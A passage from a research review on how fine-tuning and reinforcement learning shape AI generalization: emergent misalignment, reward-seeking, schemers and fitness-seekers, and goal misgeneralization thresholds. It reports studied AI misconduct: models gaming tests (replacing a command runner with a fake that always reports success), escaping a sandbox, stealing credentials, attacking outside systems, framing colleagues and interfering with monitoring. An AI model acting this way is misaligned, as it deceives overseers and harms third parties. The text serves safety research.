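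Models that the researchers only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern (an average of −0.08), and neither did models with eight evil answers in their prompt (+0.43). A complete change of character should affect near and distant questions alike, so fine-tuning evidently does something else. Changing only the format of the data, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, which presumably would not happen if fine-tuning had simply given the model a malicious character.

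The two groups also disagree about whether different datasets lead to the same internal change. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from each fine-tuned model by comparing activations. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those from medical advice and insecure code were not (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. Li and colleagues extracted their directions after fine-tuning, whereas the persona-subspace study used directions from the model before fine-tuning. Running both methods on the same models and datasets would show whether this difference explains the disagreement.

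Some evidence falls between these positions. Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the corresponding pretrained models, question by question. On their two larger question sets, the harmlessness scores correlated at about 0.3, so the pretrained model's answers account for roughly a tenth of the variation. Internal activations from before the fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation. Zhang and colleagues point out that if pretraining alone determined the scores, different narrow datasets would produce nearly the same scores on each question, and they did not.

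Defenders of the candidate view can answer that a character may behave differently in different contexts. In the same self-report study, a model fine-tuned to answer trivia questions with confident falsehoods also gave false answers to direct questions of any kind, but only under certain system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). But if a character can vary with context in any way, the view can explain every result after the fact, so its defenders need independent evidence about which characters a model contains.

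### Reinforcement learning on a mixture of policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, avoided that problem by installing the candidates themselves. A policy is a rule for responding to prompts. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, each of which it follows with some probability *w*ᵢ, and ask what reinforcement learning does to these weights. If policy *i* earns average reward *r*ᵢ in training and the mixture as a whole earns *r̄*, the odds between two policies change at the rate

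$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j}=w_i(r_i-\bar r)-w_j(r_j-\bar r)$$

Policies that earn less than the best eventually disappear. Suppose three policies have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, so the right-hand side for the first two policies is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, and the first policy pulls ahead of the second although both earn the same reward. In this idealized form of reinforcement learning, the more probable of two equally rewarded candidates increases its lead, whereas Bayes' rule keeps the odds the same between two candidates that fit equally well.

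The researchers labeled each multiple-choice science question "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". A policy called Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and one called Bob does the reverse. Each begins its answers with its name, so the researchers could see which policy was active. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on 1,500 transcripts split equally between the two policies, and it learned to answer as each about half the time.

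They then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. Across five random seeds, the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to 0% under label B. Training on label B instead led the model to answer as Bob. Since Alice's share doubled, accuracy under label A should have doubled too. Barzdukas and colleagues traced the shortfall to always taking the model's most probable answer, which exaggerates small imbalances in the mixture. In preliminary runs with randomly sampled answers, accuracy doubled from 30% to 60%.

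The same pattern appeared in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. It also appeared when the policies differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, rather than in name. In a version with six labels, a model trained on any three learned to refuse questions under the other three. In another version, where the labels were years, training on 2025 tasks improved the model on those tasks but not on 2026 or 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks still did not help with 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would always find that it failed on the next ones.

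These experiments show that training can select among policies without changing what a model can do. They don't show that pretraining produces such policies, because the researchers added Alice and Bob by fine-tuning. The researchers also describe the setup as deliberately simple and perhaps unlike natural failures.

### Predicting the side effects

A useful theory of candidates would predict which character a dataset will bring out. Terry (2026) tested such a prediction in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples naming teams from the American South as its favorites and another copy on 98 examples naming teams from coastal states. He expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. He asked both models nine questions, fixed beforehand, on topics such as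 abortion, immigration and the two main parties, with answers on a scale from 0 to 9.

The two models gave similar answers, and neither leaned clearly left or right. Both became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. Their answers were much more spread out than those of the original model, which had put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. When asked to explain their more extreme ratings, the fine-tuned models often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense.

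Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denies having, or may have become less coherent. The first explanation fits the candidate view, because both datasets contain a speaker with firm preferences and only one contains a southerner. But nobody proposed the character with firm preferences before seeing the results. A third model, fine-tuned to name favorite foods, could have shown whether sports or regions mattered.

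Explicitly political data do generalize politically. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The effects weakened on questions further from politics, much as in Li and colleagues' experiments, but still appeared on a separate task that measures gender bias. Synthetic documents presenting facts about factory farming, the gig economy or excessive medical diagnosis changed the models' attitudes only on closely related questions.

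Ye and colleagues tested prediction on a larger scale. They used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets, most of which look like ordinary training data but bring out one of eight unrelated behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or speaking as if from the 19th century. Many had the same effect on models of other sizes and from other developers, as expected if different models learn similar characters from similar text. The team then showed 64 datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to pick out the side effect. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time.

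The human score isn't a fair measure of how predictable fine-tuning usually is, because the search favored datasets whose effects were hard to guess. Some of the effects are also small, since a dataset qualified if the behavior appeared clearly more often than usual and in at least three test answers. The language model's better score is some evidence that the effects follow a pattern learnable from text, but it doesn't show whether that pattern consists of characters, overlapping directions in the weights, or something else.

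## The view that reward selects whatever scores well

In Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning made a model answer as whichever policy earned reward, regardless of what that policy did under the other label. Under the fifth explanation, training likewise strengthens any motive that produces high-scoring behavior, including motives the developer never had in mind. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is the main author of a detailed version called the behavioral selection model.

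### Several motives behind the same behavior

The behavioral selection model is meant to predict which "cognitive patterns" will control an AI in deployment. A cognitive pattern is anything inside the AI that drives its actions, such as a goal or a habit. Mallen's follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes the method as tracing a chain of consequences. An action in training, such as passing a test, leads to reward. The reward causes training to reinforce the pattern behind the action, which gives that pattern more influence in deployment. That influence could bring long-term power. A pattern can be directed at any step in this chain and still produce the same actions in training.

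A fitness-seeker aims at reward itself, or at being the pattern that training selects. A schemer scores well because being selected helps it get something else, such as power to pursue a long-term goal. A kludge is a collection of narrower habits that happen to earn reward, such as flattering the user. An AI that wants to do the intended task can also earn full reward, but only if the reward is accurate.

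Suppose a developer trains an AI on programming tasks, and for some of them a program can pass the tests without doing the task. Earning reward this way is an example of reward hacking.

| Motive | Sound tests | Tests that a program can fool | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the intended task | Solves the task | Solves it honestly, sometimes for less reward | Keeps doing the task |
| Seek a high score | Solves the task | Cheats | Looks for a score, perhaps acting as if still in training |
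| Pursue another aim by scoring well | Solves the task | Cheats | Pursues the other aim when it can |
| Follow habits that earned reward | Solves the task | Cheats in familiar ways | Repeats the habits, with little skill at new strategies |

If every test is sound, the training record fits all four motives. Faulty tests distinguish the intended motive from the other three, as counterexamples would, but the reward then favors cheating. Adding more tasks with faulty tests therefore makes the intended motive less likely to survive training.

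Reward can only strengthen behavior that the model already tries. Suppose an honest policy earns 0.95 on average because one test in 20 is faulty, while a policy that cheats on the faulty tests earns 1. In the mixture equation that Barzdukas and colleagues used, the log-odds of cheating rise at a rate of 0.025 if the model follows each policy half the time. If it follows the cheating policy only 1% of the time, the rate is about 0.001, roughly 25 times slower. Because reward strengthens rare behavior so slowly, experimenters often tell models about the available cheats, which may affect what the models learn besides cheating.

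### What decides between equally rewarded motives

When several motives earn the same reward, the behavioral selection model does not predict which one training will produce. Mallen then relies on what he calls implicit priors, which are properties of a motive other than the reward it earns. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, he argues that a single goal that applies in every context may have an advantage over a kludge of context-specific motives, because training reinforces it in more situations. Schemers and fitness-seekers both have such a goal, but a schemer also needs reasoning such as "score well only while this serves my long-term aim." If the condition about when to stop never comes into play during training, it may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

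The opposing argument is that a very wide variety of long-term goals would lead an AI to score well as a means to power, so training could easily find one of them. Neither argument is backed by a measurement of which motives are simpler for a neural network to learn. When rewards are equal, the behavioral selection model therefore has to rely on the same factors as the other explanations, such as the learner's design or the characters learned in pretraining.

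Ties also occur among fitness-seekers. One kind wants reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another wants only the return on its current action, which in reinforcement learning is the sum of later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If γ is 0.5, a reward of 1 now gives a return of 1, while a reward of 3 two steps later gives 0.75. The return-seeker takes the immediate reward and the episode-seeker waits for the larger one. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode, without discounting, so the two goals lead to the same behavior. The difference could still matter later, because an AI that cares about a whole episode has more reason to coordinate a long series of harmful actions than one that cares about a single action.

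### The author's later criticism

In the follow-up post, Mallen lists several things his model leaves out. He writes that reflection and deliberation, for example, might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. He compares this to the way culture, as well as natural selection, strongly shapes people's motives. An AI's motives could also change during deployment, especially if copies of it can share memories or keep learning.

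He later made a more basic criticism, that the model assumes an AI with perfect situational awareness and planning, one that knows exactly how its training works and when it will receive reward. Current AIs, he wrote, rarely reason about their training in such detail, and to the extent that they care about either, they care more about "score" than about "reward". He also thought he had neglected kludges, partly because they are numerous and messy and so harder to analyze. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehavior, such as hardcoding test answers or playing down problems, as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

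### Whether models come to want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot receives reward for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, such as recognizing trash, moving toward it and putting it away. On this account the robot ends up with trash-related habits tied to particular situations, and it has no reason to value the reward signal, which it may never have represented. A model that tries hard to pass its tests does not by itself refute Turner, because his claim is only about what agents value intrinsically and primarily.

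The essayist gwern replied to Turner that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post asking for proofs or experiments to settle the question. Other critics say Turner's argument covers a narrow, outdated class of agents that excludes language models.

The two positions predict different behavior when a model learns something new about what its grader (whatever scores its work) rewards. A model with fixed habits should carry on as before, while one that pursues reward should change its behavior at once. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, run at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems for deception.

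They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles and papers written as if some claim were true. One copy of a model read documents in which the grader rewards a coding style *f* and an opposing authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the alternative. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The grader gap is the difference between the two copies in how often they use the style:

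$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the alternative})$$

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second uses it 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. The opposing authority is there to rule out another explanation, that the model uses the grader's taste to infer what the user wants.

The gap grew during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, while the corresponding gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The same happened in an honesty evaluation where a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. Whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded at a late checkpoint than at an early one.

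These results count against a purely habit-based account, because the researchers changed the models' behavior by changing what the models believed about the grader. They don't show that the models valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by its effect on behavior, so their measure would also count a model that pleases the grader to protect some other aim as reward-seeking. Turner could also reply that training had built a habit of working out what graders want.

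### Broad misalignment after cheating

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that learned to cheat in the coding environments the company uses to train its products. The models also misbehaved in ways that no training task had rewarded. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers taught a pretrained model how to manipulate rewards, through either hints or synthetic documents, and then trained it in these environments, where it cheated pervasively, as expected. As quoted by CyberScoop, the paper reports that such models also pretended to share their developer's aims, undermined safety research, interfered with monitoring, worked with hackers, framed colleagues and reasoned about harmful goals. This resembles emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code, except that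 here the model learned the bad behavior from reward.

Outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training environments, so researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS. The models reliably learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats, but they did not consistently become broadly misaligned. In the prompted runs with the most egregious misalignment, the rate of misaligned answers, averaged over six evaluations, was between 4.0% and 6.4%.

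Olmo models that had read about the cheats in documents scored higher, from 5.7% to 12.8%. In the run that scored 12.8%, most of the total came from one evaluation, in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague. The model did so 65% of the time but averaged only 2.4% on the other five evaluations, so the overall average can make misbehavior in one scenario look broad.

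Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a stronger effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so cheating was the main way to pass, for example by exiting before the tests ran. The prompt described the cheats. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Misalignment rose as they learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to.

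### Cheating without broad misalignment

A study from July 2026 had a different result. The researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of coding tasks with weaknesses in their scoring. They didn't describe the cheats to the models, which found them by trial. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before it cheated. In one environment, where it could not overwrite the tests, it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

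The cheating spread to some environments not used in training. For example, in a new task about acquiring more processors than allowed to speed up a calculation, the model computed the answers before the timer started. Both models attempted cheats much more often than their untrained versions on held-out tests, including a chess environment. But in a maze task, where the model could have found and exploited the file containing the reward function, it often didn't look.

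Both models scored around zero on the six evaluations from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes failed the one about disrupting a monitor, both before and after training. The researchers also tried to bring out misalignment by telling a model, partway through training, that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, but the model's behavior on the misalignment evaluations hardly changed.

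| | Anthropic, November 2025 | July 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Anthropic's own pretrained model | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, already trained as assistants |
| Tasks | Anthropic's production coding environments | Public and custom coding environments |
| Cheats | A few that worked on every task | Many, some of which depended on the task |
| How the model learned of them | Hints or synthetic documents | Trial during training |
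| Broad misalignment | Yes | Almost none |

The difference may come from the models themselves. Kimi and GPT-OSS had already been through their developers' training, which may have separated cheating from malice. But Llama-3.3-70B had also been trained as an assistant, and it still became misaligned. The July researchers also made both of their models broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on examples of bad behavior, so the models were capable of it. Models trained to reason at length before answering may resist the effect in reinforcement learning. This fits Golechha and colleagues' prompted runs, in which GPT-OSS 120b became only minimally more misaligned.

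Another possible explanation is what the models knew about cheating beforehand. Documents or hints may present reward hacking as a single trait, which a model associates with bad characters, whereas a model that discovers cheats by trial may learn them only as techniques. Broad misalignment also appeared in prompted runs without documents, but hints could play the same role. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that documents can strengthen the association even when they praise cheating. After learning to cheat, models that had read documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not. Putting a similar message in the training prompt instead, a method called inoculation prompting, kept misalignment low.

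The variety of cheats may also matter. A model trained with a few tricks that always work might learn that it is a cheater, while one trained with many might learn a set of tools without needing a general identity. The July researchers call this explanation somewhat after the fact, and they doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's. Their training may also have been too short or too limited to coding. A commenter on the study recalled several failed, unpublished attempts to produce broad misalignment through reward hacking. If so, the published results exaggerate how often reward hacking leads to broad misalignment.

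### Misalignment only where there is a score

Anthropic's next experiment produced a model that fits neither pattern. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew a model could exploit. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, this model broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It did so even after describing those systems as real. The checkpoint that training started from never made unauthorized attacks.

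The model's reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly. It appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader, or where misbehaving wouldn't earn a high score, whereas a malicious character should have misbehaved there too. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or pursuit of reward beyond the current episode. They say the trained model appears to be a reward-on-the-episode seeker. Mallen's model allows for this motive and several others, without favoring it over the rest.

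This result changes how to read the July study. A model that pursues scores could pass many tests for broad misalignment because those tests offer no score to pursue, so a result near zero doesn't show that the model has kept the intended motive. The July researchers also tested for reward-seeking separately. They saw large gains mainly on tasks that resembled training or made the scoring obvious, and concluded that the models had learned a set of strategies rather than a general drive.

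Højmark and colleagues tested two reward hackers that Redwood Research had trained from the same base models, probably the ones from the July study. On one coding style, the GPT-OSS reward hacker had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version, while Kimi's gap changed far less. The two findings on GPT-OSS can both be right, because they measure different abilities. In the maze, a model had to search for the reward function, whereas the synthetic documents described what the grader rewarded. GPT-OSS may have learned to act on what it knows about the grader without learning to search for ways to exploit it.

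## How many counterexamples it takes to switch a model

Ordinary training data often contain a few counterexamples to a competing rule, and developers can add more to move a model away from it. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests that a small proportion of examples about high-stakes decisions, such as whether an AI should evade human control, might be enough to make good behavior more robust. Researchers have measured the proportion needed only in much simpler tasks, where it ranged from zero to 90% of the training data.

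### Grammar against surface features

Warstadt and colleagues measured how many counterexamples RoBERTa needs to switch rules and how pretraining changes that number. Their benchmark, MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set), has 20 tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. The grammatical features are an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb ending in "-ing", and the construction that distinguishes "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface features are sentence length, title case, the presence of "the", "the" as the first word, and "the" before "a".

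The researchers pretrained twelve models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia articles and books. They also used the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on every task with 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% counterexamples, or 0, 10, 30 and 100 in a training set of 10,000 sentences.

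They scored each model by the Matthews correlation between its answers and the intended labels on new counterexamples. A model that always follows the grammatical feature scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1. When the two labels are equally common and the model makes as many mistakes on one as on the other, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so 80% accuracy gives 0.6.

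With no counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base regularly preferred the grammatical features, and it still followed the surface features much of the time. The other models mostly followed the surface features until counterexamples made up a large enough share of the training data. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched when that share was between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. Models pretrained on 1 million words never switched completely.

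These ranges combine all 20 tasks, and single tasks could differ a lot. Most models chose grammar over sentence length without any counterexamples, but title case was hard to overcome. When the choice was between title case and irregular verbs, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 counterexamples to switch to the verbs, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The models trained on 1 million words eventually stopped following title case in this task but never learned to follow the verbs.

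Most of the models could already detect the features they ignored. Nearly all did well on the single-feature control tasks, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words struggled with adjectives and with the "eager to sleep" construction. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that pretraining first teaches a model to represent grammatical features and only much later to prefer them. But their controls measured accuracy, and further pretraining may also have made the grammatical features easier to detect, which would fit Lovering and colleagues' account. Measuring code lengths for the same models could test this.

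The models also differed in more than the amount of training text. Those trained on 1 million words had about 45 million parameters, compared with 125 million for the others, and RoBERTa-base was trained on news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia. No model was trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so the experiment can't show where in that range the preference for grammar appears.

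### The share at which a proxy goal can survive

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies the same question for agents that learn from reward. The agents train on many levels, such as randomly generated mazes. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the intended goal. The counterexamples are distinguishing levels, in which some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount *C*. They make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels.

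Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize the average score over the training levels. Training never reaches the maximum exactly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it may stop at any policy whose average is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. Write *V* for a policy's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *V*\* for the best possible average. Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and satisfies both

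$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi) \ge V^*_{\text{train}} - \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) < V^*_{\text{deploy}} - \beta C$$

The policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its training average falls by at most α. Since α is no larger than ε, training may accept the policy.

For example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 98% of training levels and elsewhere in the other 2%. In deployment, it is elsewhere 90% of the time. Finding the cheese scores 1, missing it scores 0, and the tolerance is 0.03.

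| Policy | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Training average | Deployment average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Going to the corner lowers the training average by 0.02, which is within the tolerance, so training may stop there. If 5% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere, the same policy would average 0.95 and fall outside the tolerance. But a mouse that went to the corner in only 60% of those levels would lose 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 and stay within it. Its deployment average would be 0.46. Raising α above ε limits the damage but doesn't rule it out, because in this example the loss on distinguishing levels can be as high as ε/α.

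The theorem shows only that training can end with the proxy goal. Whether it does also depends on the learner's preferences, which the theorem leaves out. The tolerance stands for the shortfall that remains when training ends, so longer training should reduce it. Developers don't set it directly.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the prediction in three maze environments, varying α from 0.001% to 10%, plus 0% and 100%. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it usually lies on a dish, so the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse earns reward for opening chests and needs a key for each one. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so an agent that values keys for themselves wastes time collecting more than it can use.

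In the corner and chest environments, ordinary training misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough. Below these shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and skillfully pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing ones, so their low scores there were not a sign of general incompetence.

The dish result depended on how the researchers presented the maze to the agent. The input was a stack of yes/no grids, with one marking the cheese and six identical ones marking the dish. With only one dish grid, agents were fairly resistant to misgeneralization even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Adding dish grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce a dish-seeking agent, as the account based on ease of detection predicts. The 1% threshold therefore applies only to the input with six dish grids.

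Longer training also helped, as the theorem suggests. When 0.1% of the levels in the dish environment were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing as it continued past the usual 200 million steps. Longer training helped less at smaller shares, and even 1.5 billion steps did not make ordinary training as reliable as the alternative method was after 200 million.

### Training on the levels where the agent falls short

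The alternative method uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. If the best possible score is 1 and the agent gets 0.3, its regret is 0.7. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret on its worst mix of levels. An algorithm called the adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them.

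The mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of only 0.02 on the original training levels. But the adversary can choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret is 1. Training with a tolerance of 0.03 would reject this policy however rare such mazes were in the original data.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem generalizes this. Write *G*(π; Λ) for a policy's average regret on a mix of levels Λ. In their setting the policy can see the whole level, so it could in principle act perfectly on every level, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum satisfies

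$$G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \;\le\; \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The first step holds because the adversary could have chosen the deployment levels as its mix. The policy's deployment score is therefore within ε of the best possible, and this bound doesn't depend on the share α. The researchers also prove the converse, that minimax-regret training could accept any policy within ε of the best on every possible mix.

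The guarantee requires an adversary that can choose any relevant level and a reward that is correct on those levels. It also weakens when the agent can't observe everything it needs to choose the right action. If two levels look identical but require opposite actions, no policy can do well on both, so some regret is unavoidable. The adversary may then keep choosing those levels, which reduces the training pressure on the agent to improve on others.

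Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would not work as well as choosing those with the highest regret, because in some mazes walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy scores 0 in those mazes, but its regret is also 0 because no better score is possible. When the researchers trained agents against an adversary that minimized the score, about 80% of the levels it collected in the corner environment were unsolvable in most runs, and the agents failed even on ordinary levels.

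In practice, the adversary keeps a store of up to 4,096 levels with high estimated regret. PLR⊥ (robust prioritized level replay), for example, draws new levels from the original distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates. It trains the agent only on levels from the store. If 1% of the new levels are distinguishing and the agent falls short only on those, drawing 100,000 levels would add about 1,000 distinguishing levels to the store, filling about a quarter of it. The agent would then see distinguishing levels about 25 times as often as in the original data. If only 0.01% of the new levels were distinguishing, the same search would find about ten.

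A second method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the levels in its store. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting position but not the cheese or the dish. The adversary could therefore turn one distinguishing level into many but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Both methods need to estimate regret, which requires knowing the best possible score. The practical estimate takes the best score the agent has achieved on the level and subtracts its current average. The researchers compared this estimate with an exact calculation in which a separate program solved each maze.

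In the corner environment, every version of minimax-regret training avoided the proxy goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Training took up to twice as long because the adversary tries levels that the agent never trains on.

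The weaker versions failed when distinguishing levels became too rare for the adversary to find. When the original data contained no such levels and no edit could create them, the adversary had none to amplify. When edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels even at α = 0. But a designer has to know which features to vary, which is difficult when nobody has identified the proxy goal.

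The practical regret estimate caused a different failure in the chest environment, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Suppose a level allows three chests, but the agent has never opened more than one and now opens one on average. Its estimated regret, the best result so far minus the average, is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is about 2. The adversary therefore discards a level on which the agent has never done well. ACCEL also copies levels, which made this worse by filling the store with levels that only appeared useful.

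Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also found that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments get larger. They propose a new estimate that outperformed existing ones in their experiments. They aimed to improve general performance in new environments, so the chest environment would be a useful test of whether the new estimate also prevents proxy goals.

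### The thresholds side by side

The table below lists the measured thresholds. The models in the language tasks were pretrained, except for the small LSTM. The game-playing agents started from random weights.

| Setting | Learner | Intended against competing feature | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sentences (Warstadt and colleagues) | RoBERTa, 1 million words | Grammatical against surface, 20 pairs | More than 1%, if any |
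| Same | RoBERTa, 10 or 100 million words | Same | 0.3% to 1% |
| Same | RoBERTa, 1 billion words | Same | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Same | RoBERTa-base, about 30 billion words | Same | Partly switched at 0% |
| Sorting number sequences (Lovering and colleagues) | Small LSTM | Contains a 1 against contains a 2 | 0.1% |
| Continuing film reviews (Cruz and colleagues) | GPT-2 with reinforcement learning | Six pairs | None to 50% |
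| Answering questions on a passage (Shinoda and colleagues) | BERT-base | Correct answer against first sentence | 70% |
| Multiple-choice questions (Shinoda and colleagues) | BERT-base | Correct option against options containing "and" | 80% |
| Same | BERT-base | Correct option against most words shared with the passage | 90% |
| Corner maze (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Agent, ordinary training | Cheese against corner | About 10% |
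| Chest maze | Same | Chests against keys | About 10% |
| Dish maze | Same | Cheese against dish | About 1% |
| All three mazes | Agent, ACCEL with exact regret | As above | 0.001% or less |
| CoinRun, a platform game (Langosco and colleagues) | Agent, ordinary training | Coin against end of level | 2% or less |

The figures of 70% to 90% come from Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, which defined success differently. They raised the share of counterexamples until BERT scored equally well on questions with and without a usable shortcut. Shortcuts that were easier to learn needed fewer counterexamples, whereas Lovering and colleagues and Cruz and colleagues found the reverse.

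The definition may explain the conflict. A question may be easier when its correct option shares many words with the passage, even for a model that reads the passage properly, so scores on the two kinds of question would differ without any shortcut. Two other shortcuts left a gap at almost every share of counterexamples, which fits this explanation. Training sets with very large shares of counterexamples can also teach a new shortcut. If the answer is almost never in the first sentence, a model can score higher by avoiding that sentence.

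Even studies with similar definitions report percentages of training sets that differ greatly in size. One percent of Warstadt and colleagues' training set is 100 sentences. In the corner maze, ordinary training runs for 200 million steps in stretches of 128. If each stretch starts on a new level, the agent sees about 1.6 million levels, so the 10% threshold is about 160,000 counterexamples.

The share of counterexamples can be expected to matter because, according to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), most training examples provide little further signal once a classifier has learned to use a shortcut. For example, a simple classifier might have one weight for the intended feature and one for the shortcut, and train on 1,000 examples, 10 of them counterexamples. Each example's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability that the classifier still gives to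 the wrong answer.

At the start, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 0.5 on every example, so the total pull toward the intended feature is 500. Suppose it then learns the shortcut until the pulls on the shortcut's weight cancel, which happens at 99% confidence. Each of the 990 ambiguous examples now pulls toward the intended feature by 0.01 and each of the 10 counterexamples by 0.99, for a total of 19.8. With 100 counterexamples, the pulls on the shortcut's weight cancel at 90% confidence, and the remaining pull toward the intended feature is 180. A large network can also memorize a few counterexamples, which removes even the small remaining pull.

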